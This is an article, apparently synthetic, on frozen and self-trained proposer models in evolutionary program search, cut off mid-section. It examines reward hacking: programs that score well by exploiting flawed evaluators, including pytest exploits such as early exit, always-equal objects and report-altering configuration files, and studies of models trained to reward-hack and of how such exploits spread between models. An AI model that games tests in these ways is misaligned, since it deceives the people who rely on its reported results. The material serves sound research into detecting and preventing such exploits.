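# Frozen and self-trained proposer models in evolutionary program search

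## The parts of a search loop, and where its results can be stored

Evolutionary program search finds computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A language model writes candidate programs, an automatic test scores each one, and the better-scoring programs go back to the model as starting points. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) made the method well known. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs.

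AlphaEvolve keeps its language model frozen and changes only its stock of programs. Other systems also train the model on programs it wrote during the search. In both designs, a program can score well by using a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended task. Such a program is called an exploit, and gaining reward this way is called reward hacking. A stored exploit is easy to delete. However, training can also make the model more likely to produce exploits, perhaps even on tasks unrelated to the original search, and deleting programs does not reverse that. The central question is when training has this effect.

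### The loop

A search system has five parts: a task description, a proposer (the language model that writes candidates), an evaluator that scores them, an archive that holds candidates with their scores, and a selection rule.

In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a starting program, with markers around the blocks the system may rewrite, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores to maximize. The starting program can be as crude as a function that returns a constant, and the evaluation function is often short. For example, an evaluation function for finding large graphs with some property runs the candidate program to generate a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google runs the models, the program database and the component that assembles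 prompts, while the customer has to build the evaluator. The customer is therefore usually the source of any flaws in the scoring.

The selection rule determines which programs stay in the archive and which of those become parents of new ones. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), only the top fifth of the archive can become parents, with probability proportional to score. AlphaEvolve's rule is more elaborate and is designed to preserve variety. A winner is any candidate that the rule keeps or rewards, whether or not it does what the user intended.

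Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, give a notation that covers searches with and without training. Write d for the task description, H for the archive, s for a parent program and c for the other material that goes into the prompt, such as earlier attempts and their scores. The proposer is π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and π_θ(· | d, s, c) is the probability it gives to each possible answer when its prompt contains d, s and c. One pass of the loop, slightly simplified, is:

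```
s, c  ~  reuse(H)                    select a parent and context
a     ~  π_θ(· | d, s, c)            the proposer writes an answer
s′    =  T(a)                        turn the answer into a new candidate
r     =  R(s′)                       the evaluator scores it
H     ←  H ∪ {(s, a, s′, r)}         add the attempt to the archive
θ     ←  train(θ, (d, s, c, a, r))   optional: update the weights
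```

When the budget runs out, the system returns the candidate with the highest r. Some systems check candidates again after scoring them and before storing them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses a second agent to review candidates and reject those that exploit the evaluation function.

The two families differ only in the optional last line, which updates θ. A frozen proposer skips it, so θ is the same at the end of the run as at the start. A trained proposer runs it many times. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system, TTT-Discover, draws 512 answers, makes one update from the whole batch, and repeats this 50 times on a single problem. This is test-time training, which means training on the problem to be solved. Other systems search for a while, keep the best results and then train the model to imitate them, which is called expert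 iteration. Frozen and trained proposers can all use the same evaluator, archive and selection rule.

### Weights and context

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that control how it turns input text into output text. Training determines their values. The model's context is the text it receives on one call. In the much simpler function y = θx, θ corresponds to the weights and x to the context. If θ is 2, the inputs 3 and 4 give different outputs, 6 and 8, though the function stays the same. Changing θ to 3 changes the output for every input except zero, including inputs nobody has tried.

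In the loop, s and c take the role of x, and they can change a great deal during a run. A typical AlphaEvolve prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, the current program, and a request to improve it. The current program is crude at first, but after hundreds of rounds it is the product of many selected edits, and a modest change to it gives a better program than anything from the first round. The model has adapted in a sense, but the adaptation is in the prompt, though someone who looked only at the output could easily conclude that the model had learned. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies this kind of adaptation without weight updates. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues put it, experience in a frozen loop can improve the next prompt but cannot improve π_θ. If the model is given its first prompt again, its answers follow the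 same distribution as in the first round.

Prompt length is also limited. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* gives a practical limit of about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), beyond which the quality of the proposed changes falls. Each prompt therefore includes only a few programs from a large archive, and stored programs that are never selected have no effect on what the proposer writes.

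A weight update can affect unrelated tasks, because training on a sorting program changes weights that the model also uses to plan routes or write letters. Most of the disagreement about trained proposers is about how much the update changes the model's behaviour on those other tasks, which is an empirical question.

### Where a result can stay

A search can leave its results in five places, which differ in how long they last and how easily anyone can undo them.

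| Place | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | As long as someone runs or copies it | Anyone with the file | Withdraw or replace the file |
| The archive and prompts | For the run, or until the operator clears the store | The operator | Delete the entry, its descendants and any advice drawn from it |
| A harness | Across runs, and across models | Anyone with the files | Reverse the edit |
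| An adapter | As long as someone loads it with the model | Its holder, but only as numbers | Unload the whole adapter |
| The base weights | In every later use of the model and of models built from it | Whoever holds the weights, again only as numbers | Go back to an earlier copy, or retrain |

How long an archive entry survives depends on the system. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a database that ranks its programs and deletes some when it is full. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, Google's service logs the full source code of every candidate, and accounts with an editor or administrator role can query the log. A customer can also resume a finished experiment, and an exploit still in its selection pool can then become a parent again. OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of the same design, lets an operator write custom rules for admitting and evicting programs,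 but no rule can reject the initial program. AlphaEvolve can also keep a separate database of instructions that the model wrote for itself, and clearing only the programs would leave those instructions in place.

A harness is the set of prompts, tools and control code through which a model works. In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep the program-writing model (the "executor") frozen and train a second model (the "proposer") to write harnesses for it. Each harness consists of named, readable files, so a person can see what an edit changed. When they gave harnesses developed with one 9-billion-parameter model to five other models, each model's average normalized score over eleven tasks rose, by between 1.2 and 13.4 points. They ran one search per model, so the individual figures are rough. Still, a harness can evidently carry lessons from a search to a new model without storing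 them in any model's weights.

Adapters are a storage option between files and base weights. The common kind, LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 32, the rank that TTT-Discover uses, have about 262,000 in total. Only B and A change in training, and removing them restores the original model exactly. It is hard to remove one thing the model learned and keep the rest. Ma and colleagues object to training the program-writing model partly because individual changes inside its parameters are hard to isolate. An operator can also merge the adapter into W, but the original model then can't easily be recovered unless a separate copy of W or the adapter survives.

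Most people who run searches cannot change the base weights, because the developer of a closed model controls them. Whether stored programs ever get into those weights then depends on the contract. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google commits not to train or fine-tune models on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction.

### An exploit and a tendency to find exploits

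An exploit is a candidate s′ that has a high R(s′) but does not do the intended task. An exploit-finding tendency is a property of θ that makes exploits more likely even on a new task and without the archive. A run can produce thousands of exploits without creating this tendency, because a frozen proposer with an exploit in its prompt will often write variations on it.

To separate the two, empty the archive, hold the prompt fixed, change the task, and compare the exploit rate with that of the original model. In symbols, let e(θ, d, H) be the probability that an answer is an exploit when a model with weights θ works on task d with archive H. The quantity of interest is

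e(θ_after, d′, ∅) − e(θ_before, d′, ∅),

averaged over new tasks d′, where ∅ is an archive with nothing in it but the new task's starting program. Emptying the archive rules out copying from examples. A fixed prompt, with the same instructions, tools and sampling settings, rules out the harness as the cause. The new task excludes a trick that the model has merely memorized, and the comparison takes account of whatever rate of exploits the model had to begin with. For a frozen proposer θ_after equals θ_before, so the true difference is zero, however many exploits the run produced.

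In an invented example, the task is to write a function that sorts lists of numbers as fast as possible. The checker confirms that every number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, then times the program. It does not check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, so a program that discards most of its input passes and runs very fast. Google Cloud advises users to test their evaluator on deliberately broken programs before a search, to see that it handles errors and endless loops. That test would reveal the flaw in this checker only if one of the broken programs ran without errors but lost data.

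The data-losing program gets a high score, enters the archive and soon becomes the parent of most new candidates. Suppose that afterwards someone draws 500 answers in each of several conditions and finds these exploit rates:

| Condition | Original model, or the same model after a frozen run | Trained proposer that learned the sorting exploit | Trained proposer with an exploit-finding tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
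| Sorting, archive from the run | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Sorting, empty archive | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| New tasks, empty archive | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The frozen proposer's 60% came from its prompts and disappears when they are removed. Both trained proposers still produce the sorting exploit without an example in the prompt, so it is in their weights. Only results on the new tasks can separate the two trained proposers. One new task might be to remove duplicates from an address list, with a checker that looks for duplicates but ignores lost addresses. This flaw is close to the sorting flaw, so a rise in exploits there would be weaker evidence of a general tendency than a rise on a task with a different kind of flaw, such as one in how the evaluator measures time.

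For the test to work, each new task needs a flaw that a program could exploit, or every rate will be zero, and something other than the faulty evaluator has to judge which candidates are exploits. The sample also has to be large enough. The difference between 10 exploits in 500 answers and 60 in 500 is clear, but the same rates in samples of 50, 1 exploit against 6, could well differ by chance. It is also worth counting failed attempts. If training has made the proposer better at programming in general, exploits that used to crash may now run, which could raise the exploit rate even if the proposer attempts no more exploits than before.

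Researchers often skip simpler controls of this sort even when they are measuring ordinary performance. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving optimization systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared on an equal budget with random search or with search that kept restarting from the seed program. Search with an archive can do slightly worse than independent sampling. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew 25,600 independent answers from a frozen model and reached 0.380906. OpenEvolve, with the same model, the same number of answers and an archive, reached 0.380965, though its long prompts caused many answers to be cut off.

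The original model used in the test needs to be chosen carefully, because "frozen" means only that a model's weights stay fixed during a run. Those weights have already been trained, possibly on the results of earlier searches. For example, the developers of Finch, a family of models that Ma and colleagues use for comparison, fine-tuned it on records of evolutionary searches, and it then works inside OpenEvolve with its weights fixed. On a circle-packing task there, the 9-billion-parameter Finch scored 1.936, against 1.173 for an ordinary model of the same size. Comparing Finch's weights before and after an OpenEvolve run would show no difference. To learn whether training on search records had given it a tendency to find exploits, one would have to compare it with the model its developers started from. Hosted services can also change the model between runs. Google's service fixes the model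 for each experiment, but an experiment created in early October 2026 got Gemini 3.8 Flash by default and one created in November got Gemini 4 Argon.

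## Frozen proposers: selection acts on programs alone

When the model's weights stay fixed for a whole run, whatever the search finds can reach the model only through its prompt. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve add these findings to the prompt in different ways.

### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) built FunSearch around Codey, a Google code model that they did not fine-tune on their problems. One of those was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of length-n vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors add up to zero modulo 3, and the problem is to find the largest one. The maximum size is known exactly only up to n = 6.

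The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. A fixed skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not break the cap set rule. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities, which initially returns a constant. This leaves little room for exploits, because the skeleton builds a valid cap set whatever priorities the function returns, and a bad function only makes that set smaller.

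FunSearch divides its archive into separate populations called islands. In each round it picks an island at random, draws two programs from it and sorts them by score. The prompt shows the worse one as version 0 and the better one as version 1, followed by the header of an empty version 2, which the model completes. The evaluator then runs the new function for the chosen values of n. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and the rest join the island their parents came from.

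Within an island, programs with the same score on every input form a cluster. The probability of drawing from cluster i, with score s_i, is

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

The temperature T controls how strongly selection favours high scores. A cluster that scores 10 points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at T = 10, and about 150 times as likely at T = 2. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it. Within a cluster, it favours shorter programs. Every four hours, it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

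FunSearch used about a million samples to find a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so success depended heavily on luck even with an archive.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve gives the model much more freedom, as a comparison by Novikov and colleagues makes clear:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
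| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, outputs, instructions and background text |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
| Goals | One score | One or several scores |

A prompt sampler chooses the parent program and the other programs to show the model, and adds any background the user supplies. It can vary the wording at random to get more varied answers. The prompt goes to one of two models. In the original system, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones. The model usually replies with edits, each giving a passage of the parent and its replacement, but it can also rewrite the code in full.

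A new program can be scored in stages, starting with small tests that need little compute and moving on to harder ones only if it does well enough. A separate model call can also grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity. The archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell. An unusual program can then stay in the archive with a mediocre score, because it competes only with similar programs.

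AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. In an extra step, the model generates instructions and context for later prompts, and these evolve alongside the programs. Late in a run, the prompts may include instructions that no person wrote. For many of the mathematical problems, the run also stores the best constructions found so far. Each new program is a search method that gets a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best one. To return such a run to its starting point, an operator has to clear the stored constructions as well as the programs and prompts.

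### What selection changes

Let ρ_t(s, c) be the probability that the system puts parent s and context c into the prompt in round t. The probability that the round produces answer a is then

p_t(a) = Σ ρ_t(s, c) · π_θ(a | d, s, c),

where the sum runs over all parents and contexts. Selection changes ρ_t and leaves π_θ alone. Suppose that a certain kind of program has a 0.1% chance of appearing when the prompt holds the starting program, and a 20% chance when it holds a better parent. Once 90% of prompts hold the better parent, the overall rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 18%. If the operator deletes the archive, the rate goes back to 0.1%.

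An archive also makes it easier to find programs that require several successive changes. Suppose a program needs three changes to the starting code, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one once the previous one is in place. If the model has to make all three in a single answer and the chances multiply, it needs about a million attempts. If the archive keeps each change as it appears, the model needs about 300. This works only if the system keeps the intermediate programs, which usually means that each has to score better than the one before. The advantage also shrinks if the model is good enough to make all three changes at once. Novikov and colleagues show a matrix multiplication program that took 15 successive edits, which changed the optimizer, added random noise and added a penalty that pushed the entries towards whole and half numbers.

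Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, tested how much of a gain comes from the prompt. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four search systems and five models on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. The records cover 10,672 programs and the prompts that produced them. They picked 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the same prompt again ten times for each. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they nearly always ran, and the median one scored 76% as much as the original.

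That figure probably overstates how repeatable the improvements are. The prompt contained a parent, so a replay could do fairly well just by matching the parent's score. In one case that the researchers label "parent-revert", the replays reached 96% of the original score.

### Structure and tuning

The same records show what kinds of changes the searches made. Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure with adjustable numbers, such as step sizes and iteration limits. They took a program from partway through a run and tuned only its numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. The "tuning gap" is the difference between the run's final best score and the best score from tuning alone. A large gap means the search found a better structure.

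Tuning the constants with only 24 evaluations per program improved 22 of 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned programs compared with the final best program from their run, 13 did at least as well. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. Late rounds on the mathematical problems were therefore often an inefficient way to adjust constants. The earlier rounds still mattered because they produced the structures that the tuning started from.

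A language model also sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200 edits. Adjusting numbers was the most common type. Edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times those of other edits. This ratio was 3.6 for edits that added or removed an external library, but there were only 104 such edits and the labels for this type were unreliable.

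About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. A frozen model has no record of a failed idea unless the prompt includes it, so some repetition is expected. Most of each run went into branches that did not lead to the winning program, which was a median of only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems.

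Higher scores did not always mean better programs. For the contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 pairs of runs and problems on the private tests that decide the real contest. In nine pairs, the program improved on both the public and private tests, and in another nine it improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, lost 1,610.

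### How much the archive adds

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). In the "no evolution" version, the model received the same initial program every time, so the archive had no effect. The "no context" version kept the archive but removed the background on the problem from the prompt. Both versions did worse than the full system on both tasks. On matrix multiplication, performance also fell without evolved prompts, with only a small model, or when the model could edit only one function. The paper reports these results as curves averaged over three runs, without a table, so they are better evidence that the archive helps than of how much it helps. Both tasks may also suit an archive unusually well, because good solutions to them tend to come from gradual improvement.

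*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduced the archive to a single program. In each round, a frozen model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The control was repeated editing of the original program, much like AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" version. Hill Sampling did clearly better on circle packing, where the aim is to maximize the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. Its best run reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the two methods did about equally well. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, repeated editing did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best result of 0.380898. That result beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380923, but TTT-Discover, which trains a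 larger model, had already reached 0.380876.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to evolutionary search. It tests two baselines that don't select programs by score during the search. The simpler one samples complete programs from the model using a fixed prompt and returns the best one. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. Each new prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully, whatever their scores. The paper compares both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models, equally sparse prompts and $20 per problem for each method.

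Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain sampling did so on four. On ten contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. How a person set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. When the researchers rewrote one problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better). Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best known circle packing in three of three runs with the advice and one of three without it.

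The comparison has some weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, and a $20 budget may be too small for the hardest ones. For kissing numbers in 11 dimensions, the baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

The choice of budget unit can also change the result. Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so each attempt uses more tokens than a fresh sample. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one evolutionary attempt used about as many tokens as six independent samples, across 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. When they gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed the exploits they had found, evolution was ahead by 5%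 or less, or slightly behind, on 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23–28%. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended and sampling's had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution.

Rankings among evolutionary methods are no more stable. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same researchers found a task on which the method that looked worst with one starting seed was the best with forty. Evolution also did well in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With the same fixed model and 64 attempts per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. However, the study compared the methods by number of attempts, which tends to favour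 evolution.

An archive seems to help most when good solutions come through many small improvements, and to add little when a fresh sample is nearly as good. The same should be true of exploits. Repeated sampling can find a one-step exploit without an archive, but if an exploit takes several steps and each one raises the score, an archive can make it possible to find with far fewer samples.

### What frozen weights protect against

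A frozen proposer limits the damage from a faulty evaluator because the scores don't change the model's weights. They only determine which programs go into later prompts. A user who finds an exploit can delete it and its descendants, fix the evaluator and restart with the model unchanged. This protection lasts only until someone trains a model on the results, which Novikov and colleagues describe as a natural next step.

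People can also read everything a frozen run leaves behind, whereas a run that trains its proposer leaves changed weights as well as readable programs. Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, partly because code is easier to interpret, debug and deploy. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long that ranks machines for each job and recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The formula ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so even a poor one could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Reading a program can also lead to new ideas. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs, searched only for solutions with that symmetry and got a better result.

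Someone still has to check the results. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a mathematical discovery made with AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, which are harder to review than a few. Reading the code may not be enough, since a program that fits the public tests too closely can look ordinary.

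A search can still find exploits when the proposer's weights are frozen. If each answer independently has probability e of being an exploit, the chance of at least one in n answers is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 in 10,000, a run of 5,000 answers has about a 39% chance of producing an exploit, and a run of a million would produce about 100. If an exploit scores higher than the legitimate programs, the selection rule will favour it.

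Oved and colleagues found an exploit in a task where programs schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The top program scored five times as high as the best independent samples but placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. When the researchers counted only programs that placed every transaction, evolution's fivefold lead shrank to 2%. Deleting that run's archive would remove every copy of the exploit, but the same model with the same scorer could well produce it again.

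## How an exploit spreads through the archive of a frozen proposer

The exploit that took over Oved and colleagues' worst run could only spread to later programs through the prompts, because the model's weights never changed. Users of other frozen searches have also found exploits, and a 2026 experiment measured how readily a model copies an exploit it is shown.

### Exploits found in real searches

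Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, their paper, calls reward hacking a frequent failure but gives no count. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a program can return something the function was not written to handle. In one mathematician's experiment, a program defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Other programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of value.

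To find such problems, the mathematicians looked at the score curve, the mathematical objects the programs had built and pictures of those objects. They rarely found them by reading code, because programs often ran to more than 1,000 lines. Before a run, a separate "critique agent" checked the set-up for known weaknesses. It caught common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the search. The mathematicians usually started with a short run, saw what went wrong, changed the evaluator and started again.

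In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse, and to improve a prompt that generates test attacks on a model. The exploit appeared in the second task, where the metric counted a missing response as a successful attack and AlphaEvolve sometimes found prompts that crashed the server. The researchers changed the metric so that a missing response counted as a failed attack.

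The probe search had a milder problem. Two training runs of the same probe design can give different scores by chance, and the researchers think much of the early improvement came from selecting lucky runs. The final probes improved less on the test data than the search scores suggested. Averaging the scores of several training runs per design reduces this effect. A lucky score is not an exploit, but selection favors both because it is based only on the score.

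The best-known case is from February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrites machine-learning code as CUDA kernels, programs that run directly on a graphics processor. The system used general-purpose models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, kept a log of the kernels it had optimized, and combined them in a final stage (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions, but a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they were bogus. Sakana then said that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check (statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The company's revised report, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*,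 introduces a stricter benchmark and uses language models to check kernels for correctness.

An exploit raises the score, so people have to look beyond the score to find it. The mathematicians used pictures, and Sakana's critics tested the kernels themselves. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimize. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies a similar idea to thousands of optimization runs, with a set of tasks held out from the agent.

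### How selection multiplies one exploit

The selection rules show how an exploit can spread, although none of these accounts traces one from program to program. In FunSearch, the chance of drawing a cluster of programs grows exponentially with its score. Suppose an island holds 20 clusters that each score 50 without the exploit, and one that scores 80 with it. At a temperature of 10, the exploit's cluster has e³, or about 20, times the weight of each other cluster, so it gets about half of all draws.

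Later prompts then include the exploit and its high score, along with an instruction to write a better program. Most edits change only part of a program, so the exploit often survives even if the model has not detected it. An edit that removes the exploit lowers the score, so the new program is unlikely to become a parent. Edits that make the exploit more reliable raise the score, so the archive can refine an exploit just as it refines a legitimate algorithm.

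The rules that keep an archive varied can limit an exploit's spread, but some can also help it spread. In a MAP-Elites grid, an exploit can displace only the program in its own cell, so programs that don't use the exploit remain in other cells. FunSearch's islands also confine an exploit at first, but when FunSearch restarts its weakest islands, it may well copy the exploit into them.

### Reward hacking through context alone

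Researchers had seen a fixed model exploit its evaluator before AlphaEvolve existed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues used one model, without training it, as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote the essay. The researchers ran this for five rounds on each of 23 human-written essays, and three human annotators then rated every version using the same criteria.

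With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 judge each essay without the earlier conversation, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the conversation rather than from GPT-3.5 being a poor judge in general. It was worse when author and judge could both see three earlier rounds than when both could see one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between judge and humans was no longer statistically significant.

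Some program searches also use a model to grade candidates, and these results are a reason not to show the grader the proposer's history. But most evaluators in program search are ordinary code, which applies the same standards however long the conversation gets, so the exploit has to be in the programs themselves.

Pan and colleagues found less reward hacking with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 and suggested that stronger models might be less prone to it. Later results with code do not fit that pattern.

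### Copying from another model's code

The most detailed evidence on copying comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained some models to produce exploits, showed the resulting code to other models, and measured how often those models also produced exploits. The other models' weights stayed fixed, as a frozen proposer's do.

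The tasks were hard programming-contest problems. A model could submit a main program and extra files, and pytest, a standard Python testing tool, ran the tests in the same folder. This evaluator was vulnerable to three known kinds of exploit: ending the test process before it could record a failure, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and adding a configuration file that changes the test report. A second, stricter evaluator blocked all three by calling the program directly and comparing its output as text. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained one of these mechanisms, passed the first evaluator and failed the second. They checked 400 such submissions by hand and agreed with every label.

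The source models went through two main stages of training, with ordinary instruction tuning in between:

1. Hu and colleagues continued the pretraining of open models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the exploits. The documents described them as misaligned behaviour, but they also conveyed how the exploits worked.
2. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning for 500 steps on 1,461 problems, with the flawed evaluator supplying most of the reward. The prompt did not mention exploits.

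All four models trained this way began to use the exploits. The researchers chose two as sources: a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that mostly used the configuration file, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that mostly ended the tests early.

They then gave 163 new problems to 14 clean models, which had not had this training. In each prompt, they told the model that it belonged to a team with a shared library of solutions. They included 3, 5 or 10 of the source model's submissions, all for other problems and all labelled as having passed the automatic grader. The clean model had one attempt. The table gives the percentage of its submissions that were exploits, averaged over three runs.

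| Clean model | Configuration-file source: 3, 5, 10 examples | Early-exit source: 3, 5, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5, 73.6, 84.9 | 18.0, 15.2, 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1, 73.0, 76.5 | 21.4, 28.0, 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8, 72.0, 76.7 | 2.5, 14.3, 19.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2, 25.2, 40.9 | 8.8, 12.1, 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1, 15.7, 17.4 | 8.0, 9.3, 12.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0, 12.7, 16.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 |
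| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8, 3.7, 3.8 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.0 |

The other six models, all open, never exceeded 1.1%. A model spreads an exploit only if it can reproduce it and tends to do so. The weaker open models may have lacked the ability, but GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate probably reflects its safety training. The form of the exploit also mattered, since a configuration file looks like a normal part of a test set-up that a team might reuse, while a bare command to quit has no obvious connection with the problem.

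Sources that had only one of the two training stages had almost no effect, probably because they gave the clean models few exploits to copy. With reinforcement learning alone, every clean model stayed at 0.0%. With the documents alone, the highest rate was 2.1%. Hu and colleagues also tried untrained sources with explicit instructions to use an exploit. The instructed Gemma model produced exploits about as often as the trained one, and its exploits spread about as well. The instructed Qwen model rarely produced a working exploit, and little spread from it. A model reading the examples seems to respond to the code itself, regardless of why the source wrote it. An exploit that a frozen proposer found by luck should therefore spread similarly.

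Repeated attempts made copying more likely. In another experiment, a clean model that failed its first attempt received the test output and could retry for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5 had almost never copied an exploit on its first attempt. With retries, it used one on 14.5% of the problems it had initially failed when given 3 examples from the configuration-file source, and on 24.9% when given 10. These figures varied a lot between runs. Even so, a low copying rate in a single-attempt test is weak evidence that copying will be rare in an evolutionary search, where the model receives scores and revises programs hundreds of times.

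Examples written in ordinary language can also spread an exploit. When a clean Llama 3.3 70B carried out plans that the configuration-file source had written in ordinary language, it produced an exploit on 16.0% of problems after one attempt, and on 40.9% when both models could revise their work using feedback. Plans from a clean model led to almost no exploits. The instructions that AlphaEvolve evolves alongside its programs could therefore spread an exploit too.

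### Chains without the source

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an exploit would persist without its source. They set up chains of six steps, all using the same clean model. At the first step, the model saw the source's passing submissions. At each later step, it saw only the previous step's passing submissions, again for other problems, and nobody removed the exploits.

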